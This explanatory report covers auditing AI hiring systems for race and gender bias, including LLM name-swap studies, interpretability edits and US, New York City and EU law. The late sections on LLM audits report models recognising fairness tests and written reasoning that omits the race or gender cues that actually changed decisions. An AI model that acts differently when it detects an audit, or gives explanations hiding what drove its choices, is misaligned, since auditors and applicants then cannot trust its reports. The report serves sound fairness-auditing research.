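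*Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He et al., 2025) suggests replacing applicants with avatars to hide their appearance, but describes such proposals as largely conceptual. When software rates the applicants, ignoring the picture seems more useful than an avatar, since adding visual and vocal features to the verbal ones raised the correlation only from 0.45 to 0.46 in the 733-participant study. Avatars might help more when people do the rating.

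*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares general language models with a model built for hiring and concludes, more optimistically, that a well-designed model can be both accurate and fair. This is true, and in the 733-participant study the verbal baseline was also more accurate and fairer than the visual one. But comparing two models doesn't show how much accuracy the better one would lose if its developer then tried to make it fairer.

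*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on résumés that had no names but contained subtle hints about the applicants' backgrounds. Asking the models to explain their decisions made some less biased and others more so, with no reliable improvement overall.

Most models came closer to equal treatment when they compared two candidates directly than when they scored candidates separately and shortlisted those with the highest score. When scoring separately, several models had only small gaps between groups but were still far from the ideal result. The researchers suggest that a small shift in scores can change who gets the highest score and is shortlisted.

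## Does the three-stage split still work when a language model does the whole assessment?

An employer can now give a large language model a job description and an application and ask whether to interview the applicant. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built such a system and tested it on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. For each applicant, the model received the job requirements, a résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. It returned a written summary and scores from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism, fit and whether to hire.

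In the 511-student study, an investigator could list the features and delete any of them. A language model takes in text and computes numbers that have no labels. The employer doesn't have to train the model on raters' scores, so there is often no ground truth. A mark of 5, "definitely hire", is both a score and a decision. Most audits therefore change something in the application and compare the model's answers.

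### Changing the name

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed the names, pronouns and titles but not the qualifications. Across eight models, the women's versions scored moderately higher than the men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than the White ones. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the researchers suspect that the cause is the training that developers use to correct biases.

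A name swap tests counterfactual fairness without needing ground truth, but it tests two stages at once. If the scores don't change, the model may have ignored the applicant's race or failed to infer it from the name. Gaebler and colleagues therefore also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

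Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger test. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs and asked for a yes or no on calling each applicant. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. With GPT-3.5, released in 2023, only the White name got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. Every later model had either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names.

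These gaps leave out most of the cases in which the name mattered, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. The model with the 3.0-point gap, a small version of Llama 3.1, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, which is five times the gap. About 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name. An audit should report both the gap and the share of pairs with different answers, because an error in one applicant's favour doesn't help another who was rejected over their name.

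### Adding the details of a real job

Most name-swap audits use short, generic prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested more realistic ones in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the names on real résumés and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, this instruction worked, and race and gender made almost no difference.

The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page. When given Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumé. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White applicants or women over men. Deleting phrases about diversity from Meta's description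 made little difference.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the students' system, this rule came after the scoring. In a prompt, it is part of the input, so it might change how the model assesses each applicant. Or it might only make the model stricter, which can expose a gap that was already there. An investigator can't tell which explanation is right from yes-or-no answers, but could ask for scores with and without the rule and see whether the gap between groups changes.

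The wording of the job advert can also affect scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with adverts that used either "agentic" language, which stresses qualities like assertiveness, or "communal" language, which stresses qualities like cooperation. The models scored women 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale when the advert used agentic language, while men's scores did not change significantly. So checking the model's inputs now means checking the whole prompt, including the parts that are the same for every applicant.

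### Clues other than names

A name-swap test can miss a model's reaction to something other than names. In *Invisible Filters*, GPT-4o scored Indian interview transcripts lower than British ones even with names removed. The researchers then put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest different genders, castes and regions, and found no robust effect. An auditor who ran only the name-swap test would have missed the gap between the countries.

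Group predictability can show whether clues to race and gender remain in text, as well as in a table of features. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from applications, used a separate language model to convert each application into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers. The classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately. Giving the redacted applications to the hiring model barely changed the impact ratios.

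A model can detect a group without treating it differently. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, varying only a section on community activities and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background, such as Vietnamese or First Nations, 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint. Yet their suitability scores for the minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

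*Small Changes, Big Impact* found the opposite for résumés in Singapore, where 18 models favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. One likely reason is that the Singapore résumés listed different languages for each ethnic group, while Chen and Xiao listed only English for every applicant. Removing the languages from the Singapore résumés cut one model's F1 score for guessing ethnicity from 0.97 to 0.13. The models and countries also differed, so confirming this explanation would require adding languages to the Sydney résumés.

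Software that writes résumés can add clues to the applicant's gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that gender was easy to predict, mainly from a small set of words, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. Ethnicity was much harder to predict.

The way candidates speak is probably the most important clue in interviews. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. An investigator can test for this by rewriting an answer in another dialect while keeping its content the same. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) used a similar test for hedging phrases such as "I think", and models rated the hedged answers as less competent even though the technical content was identical. This would become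 measurement bias if one group hedged more than another but was no less competent. In *Invisible Filters*, however, the amount of hedging was not significantly related to scores, so the effect may be small in ordinary interviews.

### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. An investigator with access to the model's internals can study these lists. Karvonen and Marks averaged them separately over texts about Black people and texts about White people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction associated with race. They found one for gender in the same way.

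They then edited the model so that applications no longer differed along these directions. For one direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the layer's list of numbers, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the text's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about Black people average 3 along u and texts about White people average 1, the edit moves every text to 2 and leaves the rest of v unchanged.

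The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had found the race direction using a separate set of simple texts that mentioned no such colleges, so the models probably represent race in a similar way whether the clue is a name or a college.

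This edit gives better evidence than successfully guessing race from the features, because it changes the information and shows what happens to the decisions. It doesn't prove that all information about race is gone, since some may lie in other directions. Employers also can't make this edit to a commercial model whose internals are secret.

The edit's effect on the accuracy of hiring assessments is unknown. Karvonen and Marks measured performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Someone would need to test an edited model on interviews that people have rated to learn whether the edit reduces accuracy more or less than removing gender-revealing features did in the 733-participant study.

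In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) measured how much a demographic label contributes to a choice inside the model. Unlike group predictability, this shows whether the model uses the information. They asked models to choose between two candidates by answering "1" or "2", then changed one label on the first candidate, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far each layer's numbers moved towards the answer "1". In Olmo-3-32B, post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the final layer's response more favourable to women and Black candidates and less favourable to disabled ones.

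### Comparing scores with human ratings

The prediction-stage checks work on any score, however a model produced it, as long as there is ground truth to compare it with. In *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025), human resources managers and language models scored the same interview transcripts for qualities such as fluency and relevance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed closely with the managers, but close overall agreement doesn't rule out bias between groups. An investigator who knew the speakers' genders could use the same data to calculate the accuracy gap and the change in the standardised score gap.

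Language models' scores may be too coarse for some of these measures. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) analysed 4,600 ratings that nine models, including GPT-5.4, gave to interview answers. The scale had five points, but the ratings had only about as much variety as an even split between two of them.

An employer would then often need another rule to choose among applicants tied for the top mark, as with the human recruiters in the experiment by Avery and colleagues. The audit also reports that a language model may give the same answer different marks on different occasions, so an investigator should score each application several times before attributing a difference in marks to the applicant's name.

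### From an answer to a shortlist

Gaebler and colleagues tried three cut-offs on their applicants' real names and records. When only a mark of 5 counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. When 4 also counted, White applicants passed more often. With 3 as the cut-off, there was little difference by race or gender. The samples were too small for precise ratios, and the groups may have differed in qualifications. A name swap can separate the effect of the name from differences in qualifications. An investigator still has to draw up the shortlist, however, because Cyberey and colleagues found that gaps in average scores can be a poor guide to gaps in selection.

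A language model can also compare candidates directly, and the result can then depend on whether ties are allowed. Chen and Xiao asked nine models to compare pairs of almost identical résumés. When ties were allowed, seven of the models declared one at least 94% of the time. When ties were forbidden, the models usually chose whichever résumé came first, and there was an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between minority and Anglo applicants.

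Chen and Xiao call this ratio spurious, and it is weak evidence that the models favor Anglo applicants. But an employer with one vacancy has to pick one applicant, and if its system forces a choice in the same way, applicants could experience a real disparity. The employer could avoid this by letting the system return ties and breaking them at random.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) compared three assessment formats in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave each a yes or no, or ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no format, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin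 of error of about 0.4.

The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their race or gender. In rankings, the first candidate listed gained an average of 0.11 places. This advantage is unfair to individuals but affects groups equally if the order is random. An alphabetical list, however, could favour ethnic groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet.

The models also recognised obvious audits. When given four copies of one profile under different names to rank, they returned a tie every time, and when asked what the task was for, their answers usually described a test of fairness or bias. The same happened with copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence of a hidden racial preference. To get usable results, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed profiles of different quality and rotated the names among them. The researchers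 also tested their method by adding artificial differences to some results. It recovered large differences well but not the smallest, so it could have missed a small bias.

### Why the audits disagree

These audits reach different conclusions about which groups language models favour:

| Audit | Clue to the group | Task | Favoured group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no, short prompt | White in the 2023 model, none or Black in later ones |
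| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college | Yes or no, realistic prompt | Black, by up to 12 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated race, gender and disability | Choice between two differently qualified candidates | Black, female and non-disabled |
| *Small Changes, Big Impact* | Languages, hobbies and activities | Comparison with a résumé without them, or a score | Chinese and Caucasian men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, yes or no, or ranking | None clearly |

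Gao and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the age of the models, and their own comparison supports this, since they gave every model the same task. But age can't explain everything. They tested a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on short, invented profiles and found that it favoured White men. Gaebler and colleagues tested a 2024 version on long, real applications and found that it favoured women and minority applicants. Either the model version or the type of application could have reversed the result.

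Post-training is a plausible reason for the change between generations. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training and found that the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, while the penalty for disabled candidates grew about two and a half times. But the models hardly responded to anything in the résumés before post-training, and the weight they gave to qualifications also rose, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier level. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

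After post-training, the effects on any single choice are small. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that, between otherwise identical candidates, a woman would be chosen over a man about 53% of the time, a Black candidate over a White one 52%, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one 48%.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also describes research by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different clues to the same group changed the size and even the direction of the measured bias. Combining groups can hide bias too. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, researchers report that five leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Averaging over Black women and Black men could cancel out these effects.

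Results for gender are more consistent. Most of the later models tested by Gao and colleagues favoured women, and so did four of the five models in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés. But the effect of agentic job adverts shows that this preference can depend on the prompt.

The null result from Vohra and Ravikiran is encouraging, because their models were among the newest in any of these audits. But their prompts were short, and Karvonen and Marks found that short prompts can hide a bias. An employer that wants to check its own system for bias should therefore run a name swap with its own prompt, adverts and applications rather than rely on these studies.

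### Can the model's reasoning replace a list of features?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text listed everything that influenced the decision, an investigator could read it instead of checking the features.

Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a case where it recommended Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the applicant's apparent race or gender changed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

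In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such hidden influences. One language model suggested attributes that might matter, and software then produced pairs of applications that differed in one attribute at a time. They counted an influence as hidden if it significantly changed decisions but the reasoning mentioned it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

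In a hiring test of seven models, five had a hidden preference for women and five for applicants with Black-sounding names. These preferences were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. In a loan example, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning described the same debts as too large in one case and acceptable in the other, without citing religion as a reason. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias.

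One attribute related to race appeared in Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention doesn't prove that the attribute affected the decision. In loan applications, Grok's reasoning sometimes included a person's background but described it as irrelevant. Its reasoning also left out some of the ways race influenced its hiring decisions.

Comparing decisions works better than reading explanations. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method found 34 of 40 hidden biases and never classed an openly stated bias as hidden. The method can only find biases involving attributes that a person or another language model thinks to test. Written reasoning can suggest some of these attributes, but if it doesn't mention race or gender, that is not evidence that they had no effect.

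### Separating the steps again

The three stages still correspond to three questions about a language model: whether it can infer the applicant's group, whether that changes its assessment, and whether the change affects who is selected. Chen and Xiao found that the model could infer the group but that this had almost no effect on its assessment, which an audit of the shortlist alone could not have shown. But a language model may combine all three stages in a single answer, so the investigator can't assume that each stage will produce something to measure.

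An employer can restore the separation between stages by splitting the task. One prompt could extract facts from the application, such as qualifications and years of experience. A second could score only those facts, and ordinary code could apply the cut-off. The extracted facts would serve as the features, and an investigator could check whether they change with the applicant's name and how well they predict gender.

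The first step should produce facts rather than praise. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. When only the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulation where another language model judged the summaries, this made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. Average scores and impact ratios could miss this, so the investigator should also count how often changing the name reverses a decision.

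If the task is split, the short list of facts may leave out something relevant, such as how well a teacher explains an idea. The assessment would then have less contamination but more deficiency. To find out whether that trade is worthwhile, the employer could have people rate a sample of the full applications and compare their ratings with the output of both versions of the system.

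## Which stages do laws and outside audits examine?

Most legal tests of hiring algorithms apply at the decision stage, where an outsider only needs to know how many from each group applied and how many got through. In the United States, evidence about features and predictions usually matters later, when an employer has to justify a disparity. The European Union focuses on data and accuracy, but most of its hiring rules don't apply until December 2027.

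| Rule | Stage | What it requires or forbids | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-fifths rule (US) | Decision | Comparing selection rates | Federal agency plans to withdraw it |
| Job-relatedness defence (US) | Feature and prediction | Evidence that a selection method relates to the job | In force |
| Ban on group-adjusted scores (US) | Prediction and decision | No adjusted scores or separate cut-offs | In force |
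| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Decision, or scores split at the median | A published impact ratio for each group | In force, weakly enforced |
| AI Act, emotion recognition (EU) | Feature | No inferring applicants' emotions from face or voice | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Feature and prediction | Checks on data, and declared accuracy | From December 2, 2027 |

### The four-fifths rule is not the legal test

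The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination. Under the Guidelines, a disparity below the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

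Courts use a longer test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since *Griggs*, applicants have also been able to challenge a neutral practice that shuts out more of one group, which lawyers call a disparate-impact claim. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps of such a case:

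1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An impact ratio helps with only the first step, and even there the applicant must also identify the practice that caused the disparity. This is hard when one program reads, scores and ranks applications. But under the statute, a court may treat the whole process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

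The second step covers the features and predictions. The Guidelines accept evidence that scores predict job performance (criterion-related validity), that the test's content represents the job (content validity), or that the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job (construct validity). The 511-student study would give an employer little such evidence, because no one compared its scores with job performance.

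For the third step, an applicant could use a comparison like the one in the 733-participant study, where the words-only model was almost as accurate as the combined model and produced a more equal shortlist. An employer that refused the words-only model and used the combined one would have trouble arguing that the small gain in accuracy justified the difference in impact.

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen criticise computer scientists for reducing this process to its first number. They describe how researchers turned the rule into a "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular fairness software. A developer who relies on the software may think that a ratio of 0.81 is lawful and 0.79 is not.

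An employer with a low impact ratio can still win at the second step, so Booth and colleagues overstated the law when they wrote that every US hiring system had to meet the rule. An employer with a good ratio can also lose. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final promotion rates were no defence to a claim about the test. By the same logic, recruiters who even out an algorithm's shortlist don't protect the employer from a claim by the people the algorithm screened out.

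The rule is still useful as a screen. The agencies that wrote it described it as a practical way to direct their attention to serious disparities, not as a legal definition. An investigator can apply it without ratings or access to the model, and a bad result is a reason to examine the earlier stages. If the shortlist is small, she also needs a significance test.

### What employers may not do about a disparity

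In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted applicants' scores on an aptitude test into percentiles within their own racial group before sending them to employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice, known as race-norming. Under the Act, employers may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

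This rules out the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues prefer, and is one reason to avoid standardising features within gender.

Penalising group differences during training is harder to classify. The finished model gives applicants with identical features the same prediction, but the developer chose its weights partly to bring the groups' averages together. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, removing features to raise one race's selection rate could also be unlawful.

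The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. A developer is probably in a stronger legal position if she compares several models before anyone applies and picks one that predicts job performance equally well with less disparate impact. Nobody then loses a result they have already earned, though the Office of Legal Counsel's argument about motive could still apply.

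### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC then stopped investigating disparate-impact claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected to its new enforcement plan because employers increasingly use AI tools that may have built-in biases.

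The Office of Legal Counsel followed with an opinion on June 9, 2026. The office mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race to avoid it, and that the government may not push them to do so. It would therefore limit disparate-impact claims to cases that suggest intentional discrimination.

The opinion would also make the second step much easier for employers. It presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related unless someone shows otherwise, and holds that only arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. It calls the Guidelines' evidence requirements unlawful, noting that they list 34 essential items for documenting criterion-related validity alone.

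A plausible reason for using hiring software is a poor substitute for measuring whether it works, although employers have a fair complaint about the paperwork. A customer-service employer, for example, might reasonably want agreeable staff and buy software to find them. Nobody could tell from a description of that software whether it was as useless as the agreeableness model in the 511-student study.

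The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still be liable, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Private plaintiffs and state agencies can bring claims even if the EEOC does not.

National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC's July 2026 agenda projected rescinding the interpretive part of the Guidelines in November, with effect from January 2027. According to the agenda, other agencies' use of the Guidelines would not change. Employers would lose an official method for proving that a test is job-related, but would still need to prove it if sued. Courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles because they reflect decades of research and earlier rulings.

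A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. This could matter more for anyone who wants to check an algorithm. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that employers have relied on this requirement, together with annual workforce reports to the EEOC, as the legal basis for collecting such data. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed abolishing the annual reports, arguing that the burden on employers outweighs the benefits.

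The selection records show who applied and was rejected, which the workforce reports can't do because they count only employees. Without the selection records, an investigator would have to infer applicants' groups from names or photographs, which introduces errors, or give up on comparing groups at any stage.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on hiring software is still at an early stage. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, whose software many employers use to manage applications, discriminated by age, race and disability.

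On May 16, 2025, a federal court in San Francisco let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Eligible people had until March 7, 2026 to join.

Part of the dispute is about where a prediction ends and a decision begins. Workday argued that it doesn't reject applicants. Judge Rita Lin replied that a low score might itself amount to a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Her position is sensible, because participants in an experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues closely followed a simulated algorithm's recommendations.

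Workday also argued that its tools' effects could vary between employers, for example because some tools learn from each employer's own workforce. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court did not think this prevented a collective action, since the alleged common policy was using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. The variation will matter more if the court goes on to weigh the evidence, because impact ratios depend on each employer's cut-off.

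In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss most of the claims that Workday had challenged. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes two points that could affect other vendors. The first is that, under California law, a company that carries out hiring functions for employers can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The second is that the court let a disability claim about the feature stage proceed. The applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer health conditions from proxies such as gaps in employment. Workday had objected to the timing of this claim rather than its substance.

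No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not address the age claim, because age discrimination falls under a different statute.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it would not detect the disparities alleged in the surviving age and disability claims against Workday.

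If the tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor uses selection rates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If the tool gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of everyone in the sample, and then calculates

scoring rate = number in the group who scored above the median / number in the group who received a score

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate

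Suppose a tool scores 100 women and 100 men, and 55 women and 45 men score above the median. The published ratio is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The employer interviews only the top 20 people, 13 women and 7 men, so the interview ratio is 0.07/0.13, or 0.54. A tool can therefore meet the four-fifths rule in the published audit but fail it at the cut-off that decides who gets an interview.

The city's first draft was worse because it compared the groups' average scores, and a ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If women average 4.9 and men 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, the ratio is 0.92. If the same scale is renumbered from 0 to 6, the ratio becomes 0.90, although the applicants are the same. Using the median as the cut-off avoids this problem, but the city could have had auditors report the ratio at several cut-offs, including the employer's own.

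The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though an applicant's lawyer could use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit. The rules also let some employers rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, so the published ratio may describe applicants for quite different jobs.

Few audits are public. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use hiring algorithms and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. New York City's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat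 the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiters nearly always follow the score.

Enforcement has depended mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants are badly placed to complain because they rarely know how a tool scored them. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

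### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These requirements extend to how people labelled the data, so they should cover the raters whose scores serve as ground truth. The four-fifths rule and Local Law 144 don't cover the raters.

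At the prediction stage, the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and its vendor to state that accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups, which could include a gap in accuracy between them. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups and no minimum impact ratio. Applicants who want to challenge an unequal shortlist still have to rely on Europe's older laws against indirect discrimination.

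Vendors of hiring systems can generally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The employer must assign trained people to oversee the system, and must ensure that any input data the employer controls are relevant and representative.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

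One part of the Act already applies to video interviews. Since February 2025, it has banned employers from using AI to infer emotions from people's faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job candidates. Under the Act, concluding from a smile that an applicant is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the smile does not. A model like the students' could therefore use smiles as a feature, as long as it didn't infer an emotion from them.

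### What outside auditors could see

Before these laws, outsiders mostly had to rely on vendors' own statements. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas and colleagues (2020), examined the public claims of 18 vendors and found that few gave much detail about how they had validated their assessments. Vendors that explained how they reduced bias tended to describe testing a model's outcomes, often against the four-fifths rule, then removing features that contributed to a disparity and retraining the model. The researchers warned that equal selection rates can hide a large accuracy gap.

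*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants with computer games. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model on how the employer's successful employees played. The company gave the auditors its source code, documentation and data. They confirmed that the models didn't use demographic information to score people and that the company tested each model against the four-fifths rule before use.

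The audit did not examine whether the games predicted who would do a job well. A model that scored everyone at random could have passed both of the auditors' checks. Pymetrics paid for the work, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper, although the university researchers negotiated terms to protect their independence.

More recent investigators have had other kinds of access:

| Investigation | Access | Feature stage | Prediction stage | Decision stage |
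| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pymetrics audit | Source code, documents and data | Use of demographic data | Not compared with job performance | Four-fifths rule |
| Typical Local Law 144 audit | Selections or scores, with group labels | Not examined | Shares above the median only | Selection rates, if the tool selects |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real applications, and a language model they could prompt | Clues to race and gender in the text | Score changes after name swaps | Three cut-offs |
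| Karvonen and Marks | Résumés, and the internals of open models | How the model represents race and gender | No human ratings for comparison | Yes-or-no recommendations |
| Avery and colleagues | Recordings, a commercial tool's scores and recruiters' ratings | Not examined | Score gaps and later employment | Shortlists at two cut-offs |
| Kaya and Bogers | A job portal's recommendations and contact records | Not examined | Not examined | Recommendations and contacts |

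Vendors have the most complete access. HireVue's researchers had the features, the scores, human or performance ratings, and thousands of applicants, so they could compare remedies in a way that no outsider in the table could. But they were evaluating methods their employer sells. An employer that buys such a system could use the contract to give an outside auditor more of this access. The auditor would need each applicant's features, score and outcome, the ratings used for training, and permission to run altered applications through the software. She could then run most of the checks at all three stages without seeing the vendor's code.
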